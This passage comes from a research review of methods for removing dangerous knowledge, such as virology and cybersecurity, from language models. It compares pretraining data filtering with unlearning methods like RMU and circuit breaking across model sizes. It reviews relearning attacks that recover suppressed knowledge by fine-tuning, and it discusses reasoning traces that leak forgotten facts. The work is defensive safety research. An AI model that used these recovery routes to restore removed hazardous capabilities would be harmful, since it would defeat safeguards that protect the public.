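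The best example of replacement comes from geology. Hambrick and colleagues asked 67 people, from beginners to experienced geologists, to map an area's bedrock from the rocks they could see. People with good spatial ability made more accurate maps, but only if they knew little geology. Psychologists read this as experts using knowledge to get around a limit in their basic abilities. The forecast depends on the reverse, people using ability to get around a lack of knowledge. The two look alike in a statistical test, because if ability matters less to people who know more, knowledge must also matter less to people with more ability. But showing that experts can rely less on spatial ability does not show that a beginner with exceptional ability can match an expert.

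Hambrick and colleagues found 15 studies that compared the effect of ability at different levels of expertise. Ability mattered less for people with more expertise in three of the studies but not in ten, and the other two were mixed or unclear. They warn against reading much into the count, because the samples were often tiny and the methods varied. A study of 50 people can easily miss a moderate effect.

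Hambrick and colleagues' military data are better suited to the question. In their regression, a given increase in experience improved performance about a quarter less for people one standard deviation above average in ability than for people one below, as we would expect if ability could partly replace knowledge. They nevertheless call the interaction between ability and experience virtually nil, because it explains only 0.05% of the variation in performance. Both descriptions are accurate, but months in a job are a rough measure of knowledge. Every soldier in the data had also been trained, so the data don't show how well a very able person would do a job without instruction.

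A third possibility is that reasoning mainly speeds up learning. On this view, a clever person who lacks a field's facts starts as a novice like any other but needs less time and teaching to learn the field. This view is compatible with all three rules in the table because it concerns how quickly $K$ rises, not what a person can do with a given $K$.

Hambrick and colleagues mention, as one interpretation, that tests of general ability capture the basic mental processes people use to take in information. Several findings fit this interpretation well. General ability correlates at about 0.5 with performance in job training, which is higher than its correlation with performance in the job itself. Soldiers' aptitude scores correlated at 0.46 with how much they knew about their jobs. In the military data, the role of ability fell most between the first year and the second, when new recruits had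 the most to learn.

If this is how reasoning helps, it helps people a great deal in an unfamiliar field when they have books, a teacher and a laboratory, but little when they have none of these. Removing knowledge from a model would then protect fairly well against the model rederiving it, even if the model reasons well, but would protect badly once somebody supplied the missing text.

People who argue that a model can repeat human discoveries are comparing models with people, and the comparison fails in two ways. The first is speed. A clever person takes months or years to learn a field, whereas a model can read a textbook much faster than a person can. The time needed to learn a field can therefore protect well against a human novice but may protect very little against a model that has the right documents.

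The other difference is that a model learns facts and reasoning together, largely from the same text. Psychologists can find an excellent reasoner who has never studied geology, because people learn to reason from many other things. A developer who removes a whole subject from the training data may also remove some of the model's practice in reasoning. If the filtered model then fails at a task, it may lack facts, reasoning ability, or both.

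## How the gap between filtered and unfiltered models changes with size

Researchers can train two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and repeat the comparison at several sizes. In most experiments so far, the gap between the two has widened as the models grew, whereas it would shrink if larger models were better at making up for the missing text.

### Removing medicine and keeping biology

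Rathi and Radford could only train models too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge and tried to keep knowledge of biology. Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, infectious disease and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

The researchers trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it because even a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary web pages did badly on the relevant tests. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the number that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. At each size, they trained one model on unfiltered data, one on data without medical documents, and one with each of two kinds of token filtering. The stricter kind, which they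 call token removal, replaces medical tokens with placeholders. They measured each model's loss on medical papers, biology papers and papers about other subjects.

Filtering whole documents removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical phrases in the rest. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Of all documents, 77% contained at least one medical token. Models can learn from the phrases that remain, as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

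### Calculating the compute slowdown

To work out the slowdown, Rathi and Radford plot the unfiltered models' loss on medical text against their training compute, with both axes logarithmic, and join the points with straight lines. They then take a filtered model that used compute $C_f$ and read off the compute $C_b$ at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss:

$$\text{compute slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C_b) = L_{\text{filtered}}(C_f)$$

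Document filtering and token removal both had less effect in smaller models. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. In models of up to 521 million parameters, filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes. The amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the study has 61 million, so the 7,000 figure depends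 on the least certain part of the curve, and we should probably say only that the slowdown is in the thousands.

### What the filtered models could still answer

Rathi and Radford point out that loss is a slightly unfair measure here, because token filtering acts directly on the loss during training. They therefore also asked their largest models questions. Smaller models were unsuitable because even the unfiltered ones did too badly to show a difference.

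The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one from the US licensing exam. Their scores did not noticeably fall in non-science subjects or in sciences other than biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

Rathi and Radford also gave the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. In their text, they report that token filtering reduced relevance and coherence about fourfold and correctness tenfold, but in their chart caption they give threefold and up to twentyfold. Document filtering did less damage. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model correctly identified contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. A token-filtered model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social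 media.

Judging by these answers, filtering almost certainly removed something a user would notice. But the answers come from only one model size, so they can't show whether the gap in answers grows with size. This study's evidence that the gap grows comes entirely from loss.

### Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Roland and colleagues tested the trend on other subjects and on larger models. They mainly studied the removable modules described earlier, but for comparison they also trained ordinary filtered models at seven sizes: 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, then 2 and 5 billion. Because the larger models were also trained on more text, the largest took about 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

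About 99% of the training text was general: web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The rest came in equal parts from virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. In the scaling experiment, the filtered models trained on virology but not on the other three subjects, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer removes virology.

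Rathi and Radford's slowdown compares a filtered model with smaller models, whereas the compute ratio compares it with its own twin earlier in training. To calculate the ratio, Roland and colleagues measured the twin's loss on each subject about 100 times during training and fitted a curve to the results, where $s$ is the number of training steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

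Turning this around gives the step at which the twin had any particular loss $\ell$:

$$L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

The ratio is this step for the filtered model's final loss divided by the step for the twin's. A small difference in loss can change the ratio a lot. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $s_0$ is negligible, a filtered model whose loss is 10% higher than its twin's has a ratio of $1.1^{-10}$, or 0.39.

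As the models grew, the ratio on the three removed subjects fell, while the ratios on general text and virology held steady. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general patterns of language, which it can learn from any text, so a filtered model misses little. A large model would already have learned most of those patterns, so more of its further improvement on nuclear physics would come from learning nuclear physics, which a filtered model can't do.

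Other results in the same paper fit this. On a collection of simple children's stories, models with 26 million parameters still had an average compute ratio of 0.78 on topics they had never read about. When asked to continue a story about a strange whirring noise, one model trained without stories about aliens wrote about a dancing broomstick and a robot, while the matching unfiltered model wrote about a spaceship. The filtered model could still tell a story well. In sample sentences about nuclear physics, the loss from filtering was mainly on technical words such as "fission" and "scission", and hardly at all on the ordinary words between them. Roland and colleagues picked those sentences as illustrations, so they match what the explanation predicts but don't test it thoroughly.

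If the explanation is right, the gap widens with size because filtering removes more capability from a larger model. The gap can widen even if the filtered model doesn't get worse at anything.

The trend is least certain at the largest model sizes. Roland and colleagues trained three sets of models at each size up to 800 million parameters, but only one set at 2 billion and one at 5 billion. They also changed how they combined batches of text for the 5-billion-parameter models. When they tested that change on two other removal methods at 200 million parameters, the ratio on removed subjects moved by 0.01 at most, so the change probably didn't cause the trend. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which summarises the study, notes that the researchers did not work at frontier scale.

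### Why the filtered model keeps learning as the gap widens

The power laws from earlier also show how fast a filtered model keeps learning while the slowdown grows. Suppose the loss on the forget domain falls with training compute $C$ as $A\,C^{-b}$ for the unfiltered model and $A'\,C^{-f}$ for the filtered one, with $f$ smaller than $b$. To find the unfiltered compute $C_b$ that gives the filtered model's loss, set the two equal:

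$$A\,C_b^{-b} = A'\,C^{-f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_b = \left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,f/b}$$

The slowdown is $C$ divided by $C_b$:

$$\frac{C}{C_b} = \left(\frac{A'}{A}\right)^{1/b} C^{\,1-f/b}$$

Because $f/b$ lies between 0 and 1, both $C_b$ and the slowdown rise with $C$. If $f/b$ is 0.5, using 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times larger, and the filtered model then matches an unfiltered model with ten times as much compute as the one it matched before. If a developer multiplied compute by ten with each release, the filtered model would need two releases to improve as much as the unfiltered model does in one, so by this measure filtering would halve the pace of learning.

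The slowdown also understates how much more compute the filtered model would need to match the unfiltered one. Suppose the two perform equally at a compute of 1. At a compute of 100, the slowdown is 10, meaning the filtered model performs as well as an unfiltered model trained with a compute of 10. To match the unfiltered model trained with 100, the filtered model would need 10,000, which is 100 times as much.

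The table extends this example to an invented multiple-choice test. Guessing scores 25%, and each tenfold increase in unfiltered compute adds 10 points, up to 95%. Models with the same loss get the same score.

| Training compute | Unfiltered compute for the same loss | Slowdown | Unfiltered score | Filtered score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| $10^2$ | $10$ | $10$ | 45% | 35% | 10 |
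| $10^4$ | $10^2$ | $10^2$ | 65% | 45% | 20 |
| $10^6$ | $10^3$ | $10^3$ | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| $10^8$ | $10^4$ | $10^4$ | 95% | 65% | 30 |
| $10^{10}$ | $10^5$ | $10^5$ | 95% | 75% | 20 |
| $10^{14}$ | $10^7$ | $10^7$ | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The slowdown grows with each row of the table, but the gap in scores widens while the unfiltered model is learning the subject and closes once that model's score can't rise any further. So the gap could widen in small experiments and still vanish in much stronger models. Rathi and Radford's models belong near the top of the table because most of their unfiltered models were too weak for exam questions.

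How soon the gap closes depends heavily on the exponents. To reach the maximum score, the filtered model needs ten million times the unfiltered model's compute if $f/b$ is 0.5, but only about 56 times as much if $f/b$ is 0.8. The filtered model's loss also may not keep following the same curve. If what it still lacks is mostly arbitrary facts, such as names and catalogue numbers that appear nowhere in the remaining text, its improvement would level off and part of the gap would remain.

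### A gap measured on real tasks

An experiment on proteins comes closer to showing what happens to performance itself. *Protein language models* learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some trained without viral proteins. The researchers tested models of every size on three tasks. In one, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements.

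From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation with the measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered model, which was trained without any viral proteins, rose by 0.071, about 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one. The gap on viral proteins grew from almost nothing to 0.124. The power laws predict this pattern, which here appears in a task that biologists care about.

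The 36% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. They also trained models of every size on the same amount of data, about 315 billion tokens, so the larger models may have had more left to learn. At the two largest sizes, the damage from filtering was still growing when training stopped, which suggests that longer training would have widened the gap.

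The drop in performance also varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of it. In six tests on retroviruses, the largest filtered model's correlation averaged 0.342 lower than its unfiltered twin's. In nine tests on the family that includes influenza, the difference was only 0.018. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, which fits Roland and colleagues' idea that filtering lowers performance most where the twin has learned most. Because of this variation, a filter can look effective on average but barely lower performance on a virus that worries people.

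### A less clear result for medicine

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, independently repeated the medical experiment in November 2026 at four model sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They mainly studied a way to actively suppress a subject during training, but they also trained filtered models for comparison. They measured the loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which reveals differences even when a model is too small to choose the right answer reliably. The table shows how much higher this loss was in each filtered model than in an unfiltered model of the same size.

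| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The gap grew with model size under token removal but stayed roughly flat under document filtering. Part of token removal's increase at the largest size may come from a stricter filter, because Glarou and Jaggi hid 20% of tokens at that size and 15% at the others. The document filter discarded a fifth of the text to catch 99% of medical documents, so few can have slipped through. Document filtering more likely did less than token removal because it left in medical passages inside other documents.

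A flat gap in loss does not necessarily contradict a growing slowdown. The same gap is worth more compute when the losses are lower. If the unfiltered model's loss is $L = A\,C^{-b}$ and the filtered model's is higher by a fixed amount $\Delta$, the slowdown is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{L}\right)^{1/b}$$

With $b = 0.1$ and a gap of 1, the slowdown is about 9 when the unfiltered loss is 4 and about 18 when it is 3. Glarou and Jaggi don't convert their results into compute, so we can't tell whether this reconciles the two studies. Until someone does that, the case that document filtering gets more effective with size is weaker than the case that token removal does. This matters because O'Brien and colleagues also used document filtering against biological weapons knowledge. Their models were larger, at 6.9 billion parameters, but were all the same size, so they can't show a trend.

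### Whether the trend could reverse

None of these models has more than 7 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford themselves warn that the trend may not last. They describe a possible "U-shaped" pattern, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow, up to a point, and then less effective. A large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter missed, or from a few examples a search tool retrieved.

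The filter might also miss more. Rathi and Radford labelled their text with the help of models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer training the most capable model in existence can't do that. Even a perfect filter removes only what its designers recognise as belonging to the subject. Casper and colleagues list as open questions whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous text, how much of that text they would need, and how the answer changes with scale. Nobody casually repeats these experiments on the largest models, partly because, as Casper and colleagues note, developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and may then have to start again.

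There is evidence that quality filters lose their value with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied training with plenty of compute and too little text, and suggests that filters designed by people may eventually do worse than no filter at all. This doesn't mean that safety filters will stop working, because they are meant to keep certain knowledge out of a model, not to improve it. It does suggest that they will do more harm to the model's general performance, because if even poor text is useful, so is every harmless page that a safety filter removes by mistake.

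The gap also depends on which subject is filtered out. Medicine is a huge field that appears in most of the documents in Rathi and Radford's collection, while the knowledge that developers most want to remove is much narrower. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A small unfiltered model also learns little about subjects that are rare in its training data, so filtering them out makes almost no difference until the model is large. The gap for a narrow and dangerous subject might therefore open at larger model sizes than the gap for medicine, beyond those tested in these experiments.

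The biggest limitation is that loss measures how well a model predicts the next token immediately, with no chance to reason first. A filtered model that could work out a missing medical fact after a few pages of reasoning would still predict that fact badly in a medical paper. Its loss would be just as high as that of a model that could never work it out. The exam questions also provide little evidence about reasoning, because Rathi and Radford's largest model was small and had no training in long reasoning. The results are good evidence that larger models learn a missing subject more slowly from other text than they would from text about it, but almost no evidence about whether a strong reasoning model could derive it.

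Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would remain useful even then. A filtered model would have to reason about the subject at length to work out a dangerous fact that an unfiltered model can recall, and this would give the systems that monitor its output much more to catch.

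## How cheaply removed knowledge returns in larger and newer models

Someone who has a model's weights can train it further on text about the removed subject, rather than rely on the model to work out what is missing. The forecast also predicts that stronger models will need less retraining to match versions of themselves trained on unfiltered data. Whether that holds for larger models depends on how we measure the amount of retraining, and there is very little evidence about newer ones.

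### Recovering knowledge or teaching it again

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn a set of facts, and an outsider then trains the model on a textbook that contains them. If the model then answers questions about those facts correctly, it may have recovered facts that the unlearning left in its weights, or it may have learned them from the textbook as any other model would.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. One unlearning method lowered its accuracy on that set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single round of training on the forget set brought accuracy back to about 77%, but that training included the material on the test. Retraining on unrelated text also raised accuracy, though more slowly. That is better evidence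 of residual knowledge, because the model can't learn the missing material from unrelated text, although the retraining may also repair general damage from the unlearning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, solved the problem by testing the model on facts that the outsider never shows it. One of their datasets covered major twentieth-century events and the years they happened. Knowing the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another. Deeb and Roger made the model unlearn all the events, retrained it on 628 questions about four-fifths of them, and tested it on 157 questions about the rest.

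If the model can give the held-out years after retraining, it must have kept them through unlearning, since the retraining questions contained no clue to them. This can happen because unlearning often suppresses a whole subject, so retraining on some of the facts lifts the suppression from the others too.

Deeb and Roger also define what full removal would mean. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $\theta$ be the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer if

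$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Even someone who could read the weights perfectly would then learn nothing about which year is right. The retraining test can only disprove this. High accuracy on the held-out facts shows that the information was still there, but low accuracy may just mean that this kind of retraining didn't reach it.

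Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and report the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. One method still failed on the historical events at a setting aggressive enough to cut accuracy on the retain domain to 25%. The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery because guessing alone puts it above zero. If the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions, a model that only guesses would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%.

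The test also needs a control, which is a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger made one using invented names and random birth years. A model that had never seen these birthdays was trained on four-fifths of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing. No such control exists for the facts learned in pretraining, so the argument there depends on those facts being independent of one another. A model whose training data had been filtered well enough to exclude them could serve as the control.

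When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the birthdays and then unlearned them, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Facts added late in training therefore seem much easier to erase than facts from pretraining, and many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts of this kind. The design is also limited to separate facts, so it doesn't work for an ability such as programming, which nobody can divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

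### Retraining a filtered model

A model trained on filtered data has little knowledge of the removed subject to recover, so retraining it mostly measures how much training it takes to teach the subject from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their 6.9-billion-parameter models, which had not been trained on documents related to biological weapons. They retrained the models on scientific text about that subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors.

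For comparison, they applied *circuit breaking*, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, to the unfiltered model. They also tested a variant with extra training against attacks. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with such safeguards. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps of retraining.

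O'Brien and colleagues also retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models did no better on the biology questions than before. Those articles can hardly have taught the circuit-broken models specialised virology, so the knowledge must already have been in their weights. Companies routinely train open models further on their own documents, so they could undo circuit breaking without knowing it.

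The filtered models were resistant but not immune, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computation would restore part of the knowledge. The unfiltered twin also had only modest biology knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it scored 50% on the public WMDP-Bio test, on which always choosing the longest answer earns 46%. Because of this shortcut, they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a second version that scores each answer separately. A current frontier model has far more biology knowledge, so an attacker would have far more to restore.

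The 300 million tokens were only about 0.06% of the text each model was trained on, but 300 million tokens is a lot to find on a narrow subject.

### Two results about size that seem to conflict

Rathi and Radford retrained their medical models until each one predicted medical papers as well as the matching unfiltered model. Some of the retrained models had been treated with RMU, the best-known version of the representation misdirection described earlier. They report the compute needed for this retraining as a share of pretraining compute.

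That share fell for every method as the models grew, and it fell fastest for RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size, token removal was the most durable method. Models trained with it needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as models treated with RMU. The milder kind of token filtering, which leaves medical words visible, raised the number of tokens needed to three times that of RMU, and document filtering raised it to only 1.5 times.

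RMU looked strong before retraining. The model's loss on medical text was 10.73, three times as high as with token removal, but it dropped steeply within a couple of steps of about 41,000 tokens each. That is too little text to teach a model medicine, so most of the drop must come from recovering knowledge the model still had. The filtered models improved gradually, as we would expect if they were learning the material anew.

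Roland and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend. They retrained every model repeatedly on the same amount of text, about half a million tokens from each removed subject, and then recalculated the compute ratio. In the smallest filtered models, with 50 million parameters, retraining raised the ratio well above its previous value. This increase shrank towards zero as the models grew towards 5 billion parameters, so the same amount of text restored less in larger models.

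Larger models are easier to restore in one study and harder in the other, but both results can be true of the same models. Suppose a larger filtered model was pretrained on 100 times as much text as a smaller one and needs twice as much retraining to match its unfiltered twin.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used in pretraining | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens needed to match the twin | 10 million | 20 million |
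| Retraining as a share of pretraining | 1% | 0.02% |
| Portion of the needed text that 0.5 million tokens supplies | 5% | 2.5% |

The training needed to restore removed knowledge has doubled, but as a share of pretraining it has fallen 50-fold. Protection therefore weakens with model size when measured by that share, as Rathi and Radford measure it, but strengthens when measured against a fixed training budget, as Roland and colleagues measure it.

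This happens whenever the text needed for retraining grows, but more slowly than the text used in pretraining. If a model pretrained on $D$ tokens needs $T$ tokens to catch up, and $T$ is proportional to $D^{g}$, then the share is

$$\frac{T}{D} \propto D^{\,g-1}$$

For any $g$ between 0 and 1, $T$ rises while the share falls. In the invented example, $g$ is about 0.15. If $g$ is below 0, larger models need less text, and both measures show weaker protection. RMU's share falls faster than that of the filtered models, so its $g$ must be lower.

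Rathi and Radford's largest model read about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so the share would have fallen about 30-fold even if every model had needed the same number of tokens. In Roland and colleagues' study, half a million tokens is about 22% of what the smallest unfiltered model read on each subject, and about 0.2% of what the largest read. They say that, for this reason, a fixed budget should be expected to have less effect on larger models.

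An attacker has to pay the absolute cost of retraining. That cost depends on the number of tokens, since text on a narrow subject may be hard to find and each token takes computation to process. A larger model needs more computation per token. If the larger model in the table also has 100 times as many parameters, retraining it takes about 200 times as much computation as retraining the smaller one. The smaller the share, the more of the developer's investment an attacker can use without paying for it. At 0.02%, restoring the larger model is affordable even for someone who could never pay to pretrain it.

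Neither study measures how much text a model needs to reach a fixed, dangerous level of ability, which is probably what an attacker would care about most. Both compare the altered model with its unaltered twin. Larger filtered models start out knowing more about the removed subject than smaller ones, so a larger model could need more text to match its twin but less to become dangerous.

Both studies also measure loss on the same kind of text they used for retraining, rather than on held-out facts like those Deeb and Roger used. This makes little difference for filtered models, where any improvement is mostly new learning, but for unlearned models the measured improvement combines knowledge the model recovered with knowledge it learned from the retraining text.

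### How much better filtering resists than unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues found a tenfold advantage for filtering, but in Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering had only a 1.5-fold advantage over RMU. One likely reason for the difference is that Rathi and Radford's document filter left a good deal of medicine in the remaining text, so the model had less to learn. O'Brien and colleagues removed a narrower subject and deliberately erred toward filtering too much. They also tested different unlearning methods and scored the models on questions, whereas Rathi and Radford required a full match in loss. The advantage of filtering depends on how thorough the filter is.

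In a small experiment, Roland and colleagues removed story topics from models with 26 million parameters, either by filtering or by unlearning, and then briefly retrained the models on those topics. The unlearned model's compute ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, where 1 is the twin's level, so it regained about 89% of what it had lost. The filtered model's ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.87, so it regained about 41%. In models with 800 million parameters, retraining again reversed most of the unlearning. But Roland and colleagues left unlearning out of their scaling series, so the finding that unlearning weakens faster with size comes from Rathi and Radford's experiment, which used a single unlearning method.

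### Newer unlearning methods

Unlearning methods have improved since 2024, which could offset some of the protection lost as models get larger. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran Deeb and Roger's test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using either RMU or a new combination of techniques for the unlearning. The last column of the table shows how much of the accuracy lost in unlearning came back.

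| Subject and method | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After retraining | Loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity, new combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Biology, new combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 9% |
| Years of events, RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| Years of events, new combination | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 12% |

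The new combination also damaged the model's general knowledge less than RMU did. On a broad knowledge test, the original model scored 65.1%, compared with about 64% after the new combination and between 45% and 57% after RMU.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the model's internal activity. When a model reads about a subject, its activity varies mainly along a few directions that many texts on the subject share. Older methods mostly push the model along those directions, and retraining on almost any related text pushes it back. Using a simplified model of training, they estimate that after $t$ steps of retraining the fraction of a change that has come undone is about

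$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 t}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is how much the activity varies along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time retraining has undone 63% of a change along one direction, it has undone only 1% of a change along another with a hundredth of the variance. The new combination works mainly on these minor directions, which differ more from one fact to the next.

Deeb and Roger warned that their test might miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. The new combination comes close to that case because it works on directions that are specific to individual facts. Its low scores after retraining may therefore mean either that the facts are gone or that retraining on some facts no longer uncovers the others. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid certain people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden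 birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test can detect at least some selective hiding, although that model used an older method.

### The same method in different models

To test whether unlearning is less durable in stronger models, researchers would have to apply one method to several models and then retrain them all. The published comparisons come close, but none does exactly this.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) applied the same unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The models had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of 200 fictional authors. Each method's score combines how useful the model remains, how little probability it gives to the forgotten answers, and how little the model's answers overlap with the forgotten ones. One existing method scored 0.690, 0.740 and 0.797 on the smaller model and 0.742, 0.843 and 0.857 on the larger one.

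Unlearning thus appears to work better in the larger model, but part of the increase may come from the model being more capable overall rather than forgetting more. The score is the harmonic mean of three parts, including usefulness. A model that forgets perfectly would score 0.82 with a usefulness of 0.60, and 0.85 with a usefulness of 0.66.

A high score can also mean that the method suppressed too much. For the 1% set, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also scored a 1-billion-parameter model that had never read about the authors in the questions. It scored 0.655, lower than the unlearned models, largely because its answers still overlapped by about 41% with the correct ones, as answers to similar questions naturally share some wording. A model whose answers overlap much less than this isn't behaving like one that never learned the facts, which is the standard Yoon and colleagues would apply.

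These scores also describe the models right after unlearning, before anyone tries to restore the knowledge. Because the authors are fictional, the models learned about them through extra training rather than pretraining, and Deeb and Roger found that knowledge learned this way is easier to erase.

Comparisons between model families do include retraining. Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had suppressed in Llama 3 and in Zephyr, an older 7-billion-parameter model. Xiao and colleagues recovered most of it in Llama 3.1. They also tried their new technique on Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion). In both models, adding it to the strongest earlier combination reduced how much knowledge came back.

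RMU's weakness and the newer technique's advantage therefore appear in more than one model. But these models are all of similar size, and their developers used different data and training recipes. If one model regained more of the removed knowledge than another, we couldn't tell whether reasoning ability contributed. The results from Xu and colleagues are even harder to compare across models, because they unlearned different material in each, abstracts and code in Yi-6B and mathematics in Qwen 2.5.

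No published experiment appears to apply one removal method, equally thoroughly, to successive generations of a model and then run the same relearning test on each. Testing filtering this way would be very expensive because each generation would need a second pretraining run. Testing unlearning would be much cheaper, at least with open-weight models.

The extra training that newer models get after pretraining might accidentally restore knowledge that a developer unlearned before that stage, as training on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking. Filtering should be safer in this respect, though O'Brien and colleagues tested it against only a small amount of further training by today's standards. Unlearning after all other training avoids the problem until someone else trains the model further.

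### What a reasoning model writes before it answers

Reasoning models can also reveal suppressed knowledge without any retraining, because they write out their reasoning at length before answering. An unlearning method that trains only the final answer may leave that reasoning unchanged. While reasoning, the model could write a name it was trained to forget, and then reply that it doesn't know the name.

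Some unlearning methods already target a model's written reasoning. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, lists filtering this reasoning among the methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Such methods preserve the model's general abilities but, according to the benchmark's review, may hide the output while leaving the knowledge intact.

A model can't reason its way back to an arbitrary fact it has forgotten, even if the fact turns up in its reasoning. Suppose a model has unlearned the birth year of a fictional author, and nothing else it knows narrows the year down to fewer than 50 possibilities. If it mentions one year each time it reasons, and that year is correct 40% of the time, the model must have stored it, because guessing would be correct at most 2% of the time. Longer reasoning gives the stored year more chances to appear but doesn't create it. This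 is residual knowledge, which a model that had never read about the author would not show.

However, if the model lists 20 years each time it reasons, the correct one will appear in 40% of its attempts by luck alone. Researchers who search the reasoning for removed facts therefore need to count the wrong guesses too, or compare the results with those of a model that was never trained on the facts.

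A model's written reasoning is harder to interpret when the removed knowledge can be derived, because deriving an algorithm and remembering it can produce the same text. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Dijkstra's algorithm has this problem. Testing a filtered model that had never read the algorithm would settle the matter, since it would have nothing to remember.

If reasoning models leak stored facts, developers have a reason to prefer filtering to unlearning, or to make the unlearning cover the reasoning as well as the answer. If the models rederive the facts, filtering would also protect less. A fair test would start with two copies of one base model, train only one of them to reason at length, unlearn the same facts from both, and compare them with copies that never learned those facts. No such comparison appears to exist, so we can't yet say how much more a model reveals because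 it reasons.

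## Whether larger networks make targeted removal easier

A developer who removes virology from a model usually wants to keep medicine and chemistry. Whether such selective removal is easier in a large network than in a small one depends on how the network stores knowledge, and there are reasonable arguments both ways.

### Room for separate storage

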